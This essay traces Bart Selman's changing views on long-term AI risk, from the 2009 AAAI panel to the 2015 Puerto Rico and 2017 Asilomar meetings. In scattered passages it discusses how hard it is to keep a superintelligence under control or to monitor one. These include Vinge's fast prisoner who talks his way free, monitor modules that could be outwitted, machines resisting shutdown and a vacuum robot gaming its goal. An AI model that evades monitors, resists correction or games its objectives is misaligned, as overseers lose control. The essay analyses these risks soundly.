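# Bart Selman and AI researchers' changing view of long-term risk, from the 2009 AAAI panel to the Future of Life Institute meetings

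## The 2009 AAAI panel and its case for calm

Bart Selman is a computer scientist at Cornell University who has taken part in the debate over the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2008. In 2009 he co-chaired a panel of leading AI researchers that doubted machine intelligence would escape human control. In January 2015 he helped organize a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, where he told the audience that a good fraction of the field had changed its mind. In 2017 he signed the Asilomar AI Principles, which call for planning against catastrophic risks from AI. It is still unclear whether researchers' views changed in those years or the later meetings drew different people.

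Selman's own research, on automated reasoning and search, is not closely related to long-term risk. A typical problem in the area is satisfiability, which means finding true-or-false values for a logical formula's variables that make the whole formula true. Selman helped develop methods that start with a random guess and repair it one variable at a time, and these often solve formulas too large for systematic search. *Bart Selman*, a profile in a bibliographic database, lists at least 193 papers since 1988 and a 2012 fellowship of the ACM, the main society for computing, for work on reasoning and planning. He came to Cornell from AT&T Bell Laboratories, according to Underline's *Bart Selman*, a short biography on a site for conference talks, and his colleagues later elected him president of AAAI, which had convened the 2009 panel.

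That society is the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the oldest in the field (Grosz and Stone, 2018, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*). Eric Horvitz was its president in 2008 and 2009. AAAI introduced him at his presidential address as a principal researcher at Microsoft Research with a lifelong interest in reasoning under uncertainty.

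### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, set out the standard version of the "intelligence explosion" idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

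Good wanted the machine built, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one early. A writer in Gizmodo pointed out that later accounts usually omit this claim and the condition about docility. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, Good had already described machines designing better machines and said the result might be utopia or extermination. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

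The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took the idea further in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because people's models of the future would stop working past that point. It could come about through AI proper, large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge also argued that nobody would keep such an intelligence under control. A prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers would, given time, find some "helpful advice" that also set him free. Vinge thought built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competition would favor looser ones.

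By the mid-2000s, the best-known version of the singularity idea was hopeful. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected machines to match the range and subtlety of human intelligence within a quarter century and then "soar past it" (Kurzweil 2005, *So what is the singularity?*). In the summer of 2009, Singularity University began offering courses in Silicon Valley.

### How the panel worked

Horvitz thought the profession owed the public an answer. He told John Markoff, the reporter behind The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement", given the rising voice of the "technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. He also likened the talk of a singularity to the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. (That may explain why the idea spreads. It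 has no bearing on whether Good's argument works.)

In its published charge for the study, AAAI named Good and Vinge and asked for a "review and response to concerns about the potential for loss of human control". It also asked the panelists to consider that computers might match or surpass human ability along a variety of dimensions. Horvitz knew this literature. Markoff wrote in a comment on the blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) that he had learned about Good's part in the story by interviewing Horvitz.

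Twenty-five researchers, including the two co-chairs, took part in three subgroups. David McAllester, who led the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the subgroup on the pace of AI and concerns about control. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California chaired the one on disruptive advances, which ended up focusing on the shorter term, and David Waltz of Columbia chaired the one on ethics and law. The members were established figures in the field, including Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Barbara Grosz of Harvard, and Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun of Stanford.

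After several months of email and telephone calls, the panelists met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. AAAI dates the meeting to 21–22 February 2009, while Markoff gives 25 February. AAAI's date is probably more reliable, since it organized the meeting and prints the date with the group photograph. The photograph's caption names 19 people but not six of the panelists, including Grosz and Peter Stone, who later wrote about the panel's legacy.

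On 15 July Horvitz and Selman moderated a one-hour public briefing with six of the panelists at the field's main international conference, in Pasadena. The program entry, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), advertised highlights of the deliberations. Markoff's story ran ten days after the briefing, and the co-chairs released an interim report in August.

The two written accounts differ sharply in mood. Markoff described scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI, while the co-chairs wrote of "overall comfort". Much of the difference comes from the subject, since the worries in Markoff's article are mostly about crime, jobs and autonomous weapons. Like the co-chairs, he reported that the group was doubtful about machines far cleverer than people, and that it generally discounted "highly centralized superintelligences" and the idea that intelligence might arise by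 itself on the Internet, one of Vinge's four routes. Mitchell told Markoff that the meeting had changed his thinking, but the change he described was a wish to be more outspoken, particularly about how much personal data companies and others collect.

### The argument for calm

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They did not say how many panelists held each view or lay out the reasoning step by step. But their interim report contains the materials for an argument, which deserves to be put together as strongly as possible.

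The case for calm starts from the field's own record. The co-chairs described "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and added that AI scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing, given the hopes of earlier decades. The panelists had built many of the systems behind that progress, and they knew how much specialized labor each one took and how little of it carried over to the next. That experience gave them good reason to think that a program able to redesign itself was a long way off.

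The alarm came from people without that experience. Horvitz and Selman attributed it to novels, films and futurists, and some panelists felt that only non-experts shared the sense of urgency surrounding the study (they had in mind Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same title). Selman later recalled, in the 2015 slides *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had found such warnings too alarmist and had seen no great urgency to act. When the people best placed to see a danger coming have looked for it and are not worried, that is some evidence against it, although the origin of a worry doesn't settle whether it is correct.

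The comparison with biology supported the same conclusion. In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar because they had just learned to modify genetic material and had halted some of their own experiments out of concern about biohazards. They needed rules quickly so that work could resume, and they wrote them. Horvitz and Selman picked the same site partly for the symbolism and partly, they admitted, because it is a fabulous place, and they hoped for a report as crisp as the biologists'. But "the symbolism stops there", they wrote. AI had no sudden new power comparable to gene splicing, and no moratorium to lift. Paul Berg, who had organized the 1975 meeting, saw a different parallel. He told Markoff that scientists should talk to the public before the sides become entrenched, as had happened with genetically modified food.

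The co-chairs wanted to turn attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges", and Horvitz (2014) later explained why in *Reflections and Framing*. He argued that people were already dying because medicine and transport were slow to adopt AI methods that worked, and that such missed opportunities would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised. He also argued that anxiety about losing control might slow or even stop research that would help people.

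All this makes a good case about timing, since a field that has moved slowly for fifty years will probably not produce Good's machine next year. But Good's argument is about what happens once such a machine exists, and slow progress by human researchers is weak evidence of how fast a machine would progress after taking over their work. Anyone who doubts the explosion itself, and not just that it is near, needs a reason to think that the chain of improvements would stall.

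In a 2011 radio interview, Horvitz said that expecting a virtual receptionist like the one he was building to turn into something that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own. The comparison was fair for the systems of the day, none of which redesigned itself. But people did get from kites to the 747 in seventy years. The Wright brothers tested their steering on a kite in 1899, and the 747 first flew in 1969. When asked whether he therefore found the singularity ridiculous, Horvitz said no. He said there was a mix of views and that he had mixed feelings himself.

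### What the panel conceded

Horvitz and Selman reported that the panelists, though skeptical, had a "shared sense" that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computer systems, to minimize unexpected outcomes. Verifying a system here means showing, by proof or exhaustive checking, that it stays within stated limits whatever its inputs. The panelists also reviewed attempts to write formal rules of conduct for autonomous machines, which the co-chairs compared to Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. Someone who believed in superintelligence would want much the same research, but the case for it doesn't depend on that belief.

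The other request fits less well with the panel's conclusion. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of accelerating intelligences, to better understand how likely each class was and what risks it carried.

The classes matter because they lead to different outcomes. If each generation of machines improves on the one before by only half as much as the previous step, the gains run 1, ½, ¼ and so on. They never add up to more than 2, so intelligence levels off. In July 2009, an anonymous commenter on a blog post about the panel pointed out that an ever-increasing sequence can have a finite limit. If each generation instead multiplies ability by a fixed factor, growth has no ceiling. If each generation also takes half as long to build as the last, infinitely many generations fit into twice the time of the first step. Good's verbal argument is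 compatible with all of these outcomes. The panel had not worked out which of them was realistic, but its co-chairs still recommended telling the public that the radical ones were unlikely.

### Nearer dangers

Tambe's subgroup considered criminal uses of AI, among other things. Horvitz and Selman imagined malware that would learn about a person or an organization over a long period and then carry out a sophisticated, damaging and perhaps secret attack. They knew of no such case yet, but recommended work on security, cryptography and intrusion detection before one appeared. Horvitz later called this "criminal AI". Markoff reported that people at the meeting also asked what a criminal could do with a speech synthesizer that passes for a human being. The subgroup also wanted systems that explain their reasoning and hand control back to people smoothly, and more research on using AI to protect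 privacy.

Waltz's subgroup considered who is liable when an autonomous system that makes or advises on high-stakes decisions, in medicine or weapons targeting, causes unforeseen harm. It also discussed machines that appear to care about people without feeling anything. Horvitz had recently demonstrated a mild example, a program that asks patients about their symptoms. When a mother said that her child had diarrhea, the face on the screen replied, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." A physician told Horvitz that this was a great idea and that he had no time to do it himself.

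These warnings have aged well. Fraudsters now clone voices for telephone scams, and chatbots that profess affection have a large public.

### Dissent and replies

McAllester did not share the skepticism expressed in his own subgroup's section of the interim report. In July 2009 he discussed the subject with Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist who knew several of the panelists and thought Markoff's article read like bad science fiction. Fortnow (2009) reported in *The Singularity* that McAllester expected two milestones. The first was "operational sentience", when people can easily converse with computers; the sign of it would be automated help systems that actually helped. The second was an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer bootstraps itself into a better version and then repeats the process. McAllester would not commit to a date, but he thought the singularity could come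 within a couple of decades and would certainly come eventually. Chatbots have since reached the first milestone, well within two decades of the conversation.

A correspondent later asked McAllester whether the panel had made any progress in sharing its rationale. He answered that many people had supported the report's wording. He personally thought that nobody should dismiss a chain reaction in the next few decades, and added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen." So the chair of the group that examined the question believed in the chain reaction and wanted it to happen. A reader of the interim report would not have guessed that anyone on the panel held these views.

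Fortnow himself disagreed, for a reason that is not in the interim report. He believed that people think in ways no computer can, that "we are more than Turing machines" (the standard mathematical model of a computer), and that the singularity would therefore never arrive. Several commenters on his post asked him what he meant. People in 2009 could be calm for quite different reasons, some of them much easier to dispute than a record of slow progress.

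Other critics focused on who had been invited. In *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen (2009) observed that nobody from the machine ethics community had taken part. They had a stake in this, having just written a book on machine ethics, which studies how to build moral decision-making into machines. But the omission was still a gap, because the panel's agenda included rules for the behavior of autonomous systems. The 25 participants also did not include Vinge, Kurzweil or Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had argued for years that an intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value unless the machine's designers first worked out how to make it "friendly". In their report, Horvitz and Selman answered the utopians and the moviemakers, though not always by name. They did not mention Yudkowsky's argument, which assumes neither a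 utopia nor a robot uprising.

The interim report reappeared in 2012 as a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, a scholarly collection, with two short replies. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, read it as reflecting the field's "disappointment and frustration" at the lack of a breakthrough. He agreed that the breakthrough had not come but wrote that it might in the not so distant future, and he mentioned deep learning, then a niche field, as one product of recent findings about the brain. He thought researchers should treat human-level machines as plausible and start studying the questions that follow, such as how long people would have before they could no longer steer the technology. Dismissing such scenarios, he wrote, might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

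Vinge's reply was friendlier than his prediction of the end of the human era might suggest. He agreed with the panel that explicit AI research is only one part of a large human undertaking, and he considered better collaboration between people and computers the most important way to ensure a good outcome. He thought the Singularity didn't need lone voices calling attention to it, since more and more people would join in, mostly for happy reasons. He still kept to his forecast window of 2005 to 2030 in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), his notes for a talk at AAAI's conference on applications.

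Grosz, the panelist who later chaired the standing committee of a successor study, gave more attention to disagreement than the interim report had. Her slides for a 2015 talk, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, list "differences of opinion within AI community" about disruption and loss of control among the panel's findings. They also list technical surprises that might cause a jump in capabilities, with deep learning as the example. That item may partly reflect hindsight, since the interim report doesn't mention deep learning, whose success was obvious by 2015. The differences of opinion are consistent with what McAllester was saying in July 2009.

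A final report might have settled some of this, and Markoff expected one before the end of 2009. The abstract of the 2012 reprint, Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, still states that the final report had not yet come out. As of 2026, AAAI's page for the study offers only the co-chairs' report, the slides from the Pasadena briefing and a link to Markoff's article. AAAI seems never to have issued a final report, which would have been the most likely place for the "rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" that the panel had proposed to share with the public.

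Horvitz continued the panel's unfinished work through the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which he persuaded Stanford University to host in 2014. The study is to assess the field about every five years for at least a century. In an entry on loss of control of AI systems in his founding memo, Horvitz asks whether it is possible, how it might arise and what research would help prevent it.

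## Selman's case for concern in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar, 2015–2017

Six years after the panel met, Selman helped organize a conference that had loss of control as a separate topic on its program. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 to work on large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI kept journalists out and promised that no talk would circulate without permission. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific organizing committee, including Selman and Horvitz as co-chairs of the 2009 panel. The committee also included the three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook.

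Selman spoke on the Sunday afternoon, in a three-hour session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The organizers wanted to know what would probably follow an explosion and what people could do now to make a good outcome more likely. The other speakers were Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had just published a book on superintelligence; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who helped pay for the conference; and Elon Musk of SpaceX and Tesla. Vinge and Yudkowsky, both absent from the 2009 panel, joined the discussion. As the only AI researcher among the four speakers, Selman had the job of explaining what the field thought.

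In his slides, Selman reported a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers" over five years. He gave no survey or count, so this is one well-placed person's impression. His reasons for the change are more specific and can be checked.

### Why progress seemed to be speeding up

Selman's main reason for concern was that machine perception had started to work, after more than fifty years of trying. Researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that something else would "somehow" supply a description of the world. Given the facts that a cup is on the kitchen table and the kitchen door is closed, a planning program could work out how to fetch the cup. But no program could reliably get those facts from a camera image, so people typed them in, and the planner stayed in the laboratory. Selman gave the example of Stanley, the robot car with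 which Sebastian Thrun's team won a desert race in 2005. Stanley measured the ground ahead with lasers but did not recognize the things around it, so Selman described it as driving "blind".

Once a perceptual system supplies the facts, the older methods all become usable at about the same time. This weakens one of the panel's reasons for calm, that little of the work on one system carried over to the next. Selman added that AI systems were at last becoming "grounded in the world". He was referring to the symbol-grounding problem, which is how the symbols inside a program come to refer to anything. In the old planner, for example, only the programmer understood what "cup" meant.

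He illustrated the combination with RoboBrain, a project to create a large store of knowledge that many household robots could share. A robot would learn from video to recognize what people were doing and anticipate their next move, then use existing planning techniques to build sequences of hundreds of actions.

Selman also took the success of deep learning as evidence for the "hardware hypothesis" of the roboticist Hans Moravec, the idea that slow computers had mainly held AI back. Deep learning trains many-layered networks of simple artificial neurons on large amounts of data. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. If that is right, the decades of slow progress behind the panel's skepticism were mostly due to expensive hardware, and they are a poor guide to what happens once hardware is cheap. It is hard to isolate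 the effect of hardware, though, because large data sets arrived at about the same time as fast machines, and researchers also improved the training methods.

In an aside, he noted that the field had not predicted this advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. This may be the remark in the talk most damaging to the 2009 panel. The panelists' lack of concern was persuasive because they were experts, but within a few years the biggest advance in their field had surprised most of them.

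The remaining factors were crowd-labeled data, which gave machines access to human concepts, and corporate investment. IBM had put a whole engineering team on Watson, its quiz-playing system, and Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing on a scale that Selman said the field had never seen.

All of this bears on how soon human-level AI might arrive, but it does not show that such a machine would redesign itself or that people would lose control of it. Despite the session's title, the slides contain no argument for an intelligence explosion. They make the first step of Good's argument look closer but add nothing to the panel's treatment of the later steps.

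Selman presented even the first step as a hypothesis, that joining perception, learning, inference and planning would be a "game changer". He said it was unknown whether machines could grasp the deeper meaning of language or acquire common sense. His example, which he credited to Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, was the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." Grammatically, "it" could be either the ball or the table. A reader picks the table because Styrofoam is weak, but would pick the ball if the word were "steel". To get both right, a program needs some knowledge of materials and collisions. Language models now handle such sentences routinely, so the obstacle Selman illustrated no longer exists.

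### Safeguards in place of a ban

Selman said that more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, but they had no consensus on what to do about it. He returned to the comparison with the biologists of 1975, this time pointing to a practical difference. The biologists' experiments posed an immediate risk to the researchers and the public, and physical containment and a ban on certain experiments dealt with much of that risk. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but restricting the technologies used to build them would be much harder. Face recognition, for example, already existed, and self-driving cars and trading systems also need autonomous control.

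That is a good argument against banning components. It is weaker against limits on the largest systems, and Selman's own hardware hypothesis suggests such limits could work. If enormous computing power is the decisive ingredient, only a few organizations can supply it, and a government can find them. Few people in 2015 thought of regulating training runs, but FLI's open letter of March 2023 called for a limit of this kind, a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

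Selman found it more promising to agree on safeguards that keep a system's behavior within acceptable boundaries. He suggested provable constraints on what the system does and separate AI modules that "watch" it while it runs.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a research agenda written with input from the conference, explained that a proof of this sort shows that "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behavior satisfies requirements ψ". The guarantee can fail because the assumptions are false in the real world, a difficulty Selman mentioned on his slide, or because the requirements are wrong. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible can satisfy its requirement by repeatedly dumping and picking up the same dirt. No proof can rule this out, because nobody has a formal definition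 of "desirable" to check the requirements against.

Proof is least dependable for machines that rewrite themselves, which were the subject of the session. Each version would have to establish that the next one reasons reliably. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a version cannot simply prove that a successor reasoning in the same system is reliable. Russell and his co-authors left open whether anyone can get around this.

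Selman's slides give no details of how the watching modules would work. The idea is attractive because recognizing a bad action may be easier than choosing a good one. In his own field, finding values that satisfy a large formula can take an enormous search, while checking a proposed answer takes one pass through the formula. But a harmful plan may not look harmful, and Vinge's point about the jailer who thinks far more slowly than his prisoner also applies to a monitor.

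The 2009 panelists had already asked for this kind of research. By 2015, Selman had changed his proposed remedy much less than his view of how soon people would need it.

### What the open letter asked for

FLI published an open letter on 11 January 2015, which Galef (2015) announced in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. Ju (2015), writing for Cornell in *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research*, reported that Selman and his Cornell colleague Carla Gomes had helped write the letter, but how much they wrote is unclear. AAAI's magazine credits it to ten authors (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), listing Selman fourth and omitting Gomes, but those ten are just the first ten people who signed.

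In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories recommended more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", by which they meant: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They called this research important and timely, said it had concrete directions to pursue immediately, and named the 2009 panel as a similar earlier effort. Their request was modest. They did not ask for a pause or for regulation, and the letter doesn't mention superintelligence, human extinction or any date. A researcher who agreed with every word of the 2009 interim report could have signed it, so a signature is limited evidence that someone had changed their mind.

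The stronger claims are in the agenda attached to the letter. Its nearer-term part covers jobs, law and four ways of making AI dependable: proving that a system meets its specification, checking that the specification is the right one, protecting the system from attackers, and keeping people able to correct it once it is running. The long-term part deals with machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues argued that few researchers would confidently call the chance of such machines negligible, given the record of confident predictions. In 1933, for example, Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell and colleagues added that the probability need not be high to justify a modest investment, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. However, insurers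 know how often houses burn down, and nobody has comparable figures for AI. The agenda also quotes the 2009 panel, including its skepticism, in support of more research.

Selman still worried about nearer-term problems. He told Ju that Facebook's software already recognized faces better than people do, and that technology was arguably destroying more jobs than it created. The claim about jobs was premature at best, since U.S. employment kept growing for the rest of the decade.

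### Asilomar, 2017

In January 2017 FLI held a larger meeting at Asilomar, the same conference center where the 2009 panel had met. Selman and Horvitz were again on the organizing committee. The program that Conn (2017) published in *Beneficial AI 2017* shows how far the questions had moved toward the ones that the panel had set aside. At the workshop before the main conference, Selman presented work from a research grant that FLI had given him and joined a discussion titled "Recursive self-improvement: fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?" ("Takeoff" is the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it.)

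On 7 January Selman sat on a nine-person panel about superintelligence with Musk, Bostrom, Tallinn, Russell, Kurzweil, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, the philosopher David Chalmers and the writer Sam Harris. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded FLI, led the discussion. The panelists first had to say whether superintelligence was possible. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reports that each answered yes until the microphone reached Musk, who said "No" and got a laugh because everyone knew his real opinion. The Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*, an account based on the video, reports that Selman also said superintelligence would happen.

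The panelists disagreed about how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Musk thought it could take only days. Selman expected machines to surpass people in a number of areas, but not in all of them at once: "It will be an uneven process." His view did not contradict the 2009 report, since someone can expect superintelligence and still doubt that it will arrive through a sudden, self-reinforcing process.

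The meeting also produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) explains that FLI drafted a list from existing reports, revised it after surveying the participants, had small groups argue over the wording, and kept only the versions that at least 90 percent of participants supported. This procedure favors statements that are hard to oppose. Selman told Conn (2017), in *Bart Selman Interview*, that in the lunchtime discussions the reaction to most of the principles was "well of course this sounds good."

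Selman's reasons for signing had more to do with AI's place in society than with superintelligence. He had always thought of AI as a fairly academic discipline without direct effects on society. That was changing fast, and he thought researchers and companies needed guidelines. He also thought researchers knew things nobody else did. At a data science conference, an undergraduate had asked why he should care about ethics if his employer would carry the responsibility. The speaker made what Selman considered a very good point, that the person who writes the code is often the only one who knows what is in it, and gave the example of unsafe software for controlling cars.

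He also approved of the value alignment principle, which calls for AI systems whose goals and behavior accord with human values. He said that AI researchers had not worried much about this before and that Russell was "probably the first" to bring it out. That is a fair description of the established field, but Yudkowsky had been making the argument outside it for more than a decade.

### Capability, importance and risk

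Selman's comments on the long-term principles help show whether his view had changed. Capability Caution, number 19 in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because there is no consensus about them. Selman found this reasonable. He told Conn it would be a mistake to assume either that machines will reach superhuman intelligence or that they can't. Earlier exciting periods in AI had not lasted, and he would not promise that the progress of the previous two or three years would continue, but he thought nobody should count on its stopping.

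Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle's wording but objected to what it seemed to imply. In remarks published by the Future of Life Institute, he said that the suggestion of an immediate danger from superhuman general intelligence distracted from job losses and from terrorists who might use AI. Selman's reading avoids that implication but leaves the principle with rather little content.

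According to the Importance principle, advanced AI might alter the whole course of life on Earth, so people should prepare for it with matching care and resources. Selman agreed, but he considered AI one of several big issues, alongside climate change and inequality. He said some group of people should study it, though "maybe not every person on Earth" needed to be concerned. He then described a danger from machines that are not clever enough. People see a self-driving car coming and assume it will brake because a human driver would, but the car may not have detected them. He expected this risk to fade as machines improved.

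Selman made his main argument when discussing the Risks principle, under which efforts to address risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact". He said that researchers disagree about the size of the risk, but "I'm quite certain it's not zero, and the impact could be very high." By this reasoning, even a small probability of a very large harm calls for serious work by at least a subcommunity of the field.

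The reasoning rests on expected impact, which is the probability of a harm times its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone alive in 2017, about 7.5 billion people, therefore counts as much as the certain death of 7.5 million. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, objected in Conn (2017), *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, that a big enough catastrophe will "break the formula every time", however remote it is. His example was a probability of 0.000001 percent, or one in a hundred million. At that probability, the expected toll among people alive in 2017 is 75, about as many as die on the world's roads in half an hour, so the formula gives no cause for alarm. Lin's objection applies if the toll also includes people who would never be born. With a million billion future lives at stake, the same probability yields ten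 million expected deaths, and almost any speculative risk could justify a large budget.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to Selman, because he didn't count future lives. His argument is weak because it relies on the phrase "not zero". A probability of one in a hundred million isn't zero either, and it would justify very little. He needs a probability that is small but worth taking seriously, and he offered no number and no argument for one. His conclusion still holds because he asked for so little. Having a few dozen specialists work on a problem takes almost none of a large field's resources, so the probability needed to justify it is low.

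Nate Soares, who ran Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a better objection. He told Conn that attention should be proportional to the good it can do, and that a smaller risk may deserve more of it if people can make progress there. By that standard, a subcommunity with nothing useful to work on would be a waste however likely the risk. Selman would presumably have replied with his list of safeguards, but the strength of that reply depends on how well they work. Weld again worried about distraction. Knight Capital's trading program, much less intelligent than the Go champion AlphaGo, had lost $440 million in 45 minutes, while AlphaGo could not hurt anyone. But like Selman, Weld thought some people should work on general AI, so in practice the two wanted nearly the same division of labor.

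### "Unlikely" and "too early"

Selman described the 2009 panel's conclusion differently over the years. In the interim report, he and Horvitz recommended telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely. In Puerto Rico, he said that the panel had seen a need for careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action". In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he recalled a general consensus that it was "almost too early to worry". He said that talk of what might happen if AI began to work "seemed premature and was premature at the time", though he thought it had been good for people to meet and discuss it.

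Saying that a risk is unlikely is different from saying that it is too early to work on it. The Sun will certainly make the Earth uninhabitable one day, but it is much too early to do anything about that, whereas astronomers are right to look for large asteroids now even though one probably won't hit the Earth this century. When deep learning took off, researchers who had said "too early" only had to move a date forward. Those who had said "unlikely" had to admit they had been wrong or explain why the new evidence changed nothing. The 2021 description therefore makes the field's path look smoother than Selman did in Puerto Rico, where he spoke of a change in sentiment.

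The panel's position is partly defensible. Slow progress is mainly evidence about timing, so the panelists could reasonably conclude something close to "too early." Much practical safety work also requires capable systems to study, and none existed in 2009.

But useful work on loss of control was possible in 2009, because some already existed. When Russell and his co-authors explained in their agenda why a machine might resist being switched off or gather resources that its task did not obviously require, they relied partly on a talk that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had given in 2007, before the panel first met.

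Calling it "too early" also assumes some knowledge of how much time is left and how long the work will take. At the 2017 panel, Harris said that people who find a date 50 or 100 years away consoling are assuming "that 50 or a 100 years is enough time", as quoted by Big Think. The 2009 panelists didn't know how long safety would take, and by Selman's own account their field failed to foresee the advance that shortened the timeline, so if their timing was right, it was partly luck. A panel that really meant "too early" would also have said when to revisit the question or what sign to watch for, but the co-chairs' report included neither. The regular assessments of Horvitz's Stanford study later filled that gap.

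## What Selman accepts and doubts about superintelligence

Unlike most of the 2009 panel, Selman expects machines to surpass people. But he doubts that any machine will surpass them at everything. On this he differs from Bostrom. According to *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Bostrom argued that an AI might leap ahead and quickly dominate humanity. Selman's reasons come largely from his own field, and he first tried to develop them with FLI funding.

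### The complexity argument

FLI gave Selman $24,950 to study how fast machines might go from human-level ability to well beyond it (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Bart Selman*). He proposed to use computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed for a task grow with its size.

Suppose that the cost doubles with every element added, as when a program has to try every combination of yes-or-no choices. Ten doublings multiply the cost by 1,024, so a computer a thousand times faster handles only about ten more elements in the same time, say 60 in place of 50. If the cost grows with the cube of the size, the same computer handles ten times as many, 500 in place of 50. (These figures are an illustration and do not come from the grant.)

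Even if each generation of machines in Good's intelligence explosion were a thousand times faster than the last, it could handle only ten more elements on the first kind of task. Machines would improve quickly at some tasks and slowly at others, so Selman planned to estimate the speed of improvement separately for "different categories of cognition".

Selman seems never to have published such an estimate. Kumar lists workshops but no papers, and the grant's official entry, the Future of Life Institute's *Scaling-up AI Systems* (2023), has only the original abstracts. Only a short set of slides survives, *Scaling-up AI Systems*, in which Selman, Gomes and Williams (2017) asked a related question: whether people could understand machines that solve much harder problems than people can.

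They were hopeful because of what they called backdoor variables. In a reasoning problem with millions of variables, a few dozen often control the others, and once a program sets those, the rest is easy to solve. Thirty yes-or-no variables have about a billion possible settings, few enough for a computer to try them all. A person who knows which thirty matter also has some idea of why the program reached its answer.

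Selman and his co-authors offered a test case from mathematics. A computer had found a sequence of 1,160 terms, each +1 or −1, in which the running sums of all the evenly spaced subsequences stay between −2 and +2, and had proved that no sequence of 1,161 terms has this property. The proof filled 8 gigabytes, and Selman and his co-authors conjectured that a version people can follow exists. Terence Tao had already proved by ordinary means that the sums must eventually exceed any limit, though his proof does not give the number 1,161.

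The complexity argument has a serious gap because theorists usually calculate the computing time for the worst case, and practical problems are rarely that hard. Selman's own field shows this well. He told Creighton (2018), in *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences*, that the best reasoning programs had gone from combining 200 or 300 facts to combining millions in about 25 years. If each added fact had doubled the computing time, a computer a million times faster could have combined only twenty more facts.

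Machines also don't need perfect answers to outdo people. The 2017 slides place Go in one of the hardest classes of problem, yet AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016 without coming close to solving the game. The slides also list deep learning among the hard problems because finding the best possible settings for a network is intractable in general, but engineers settle for good ones.

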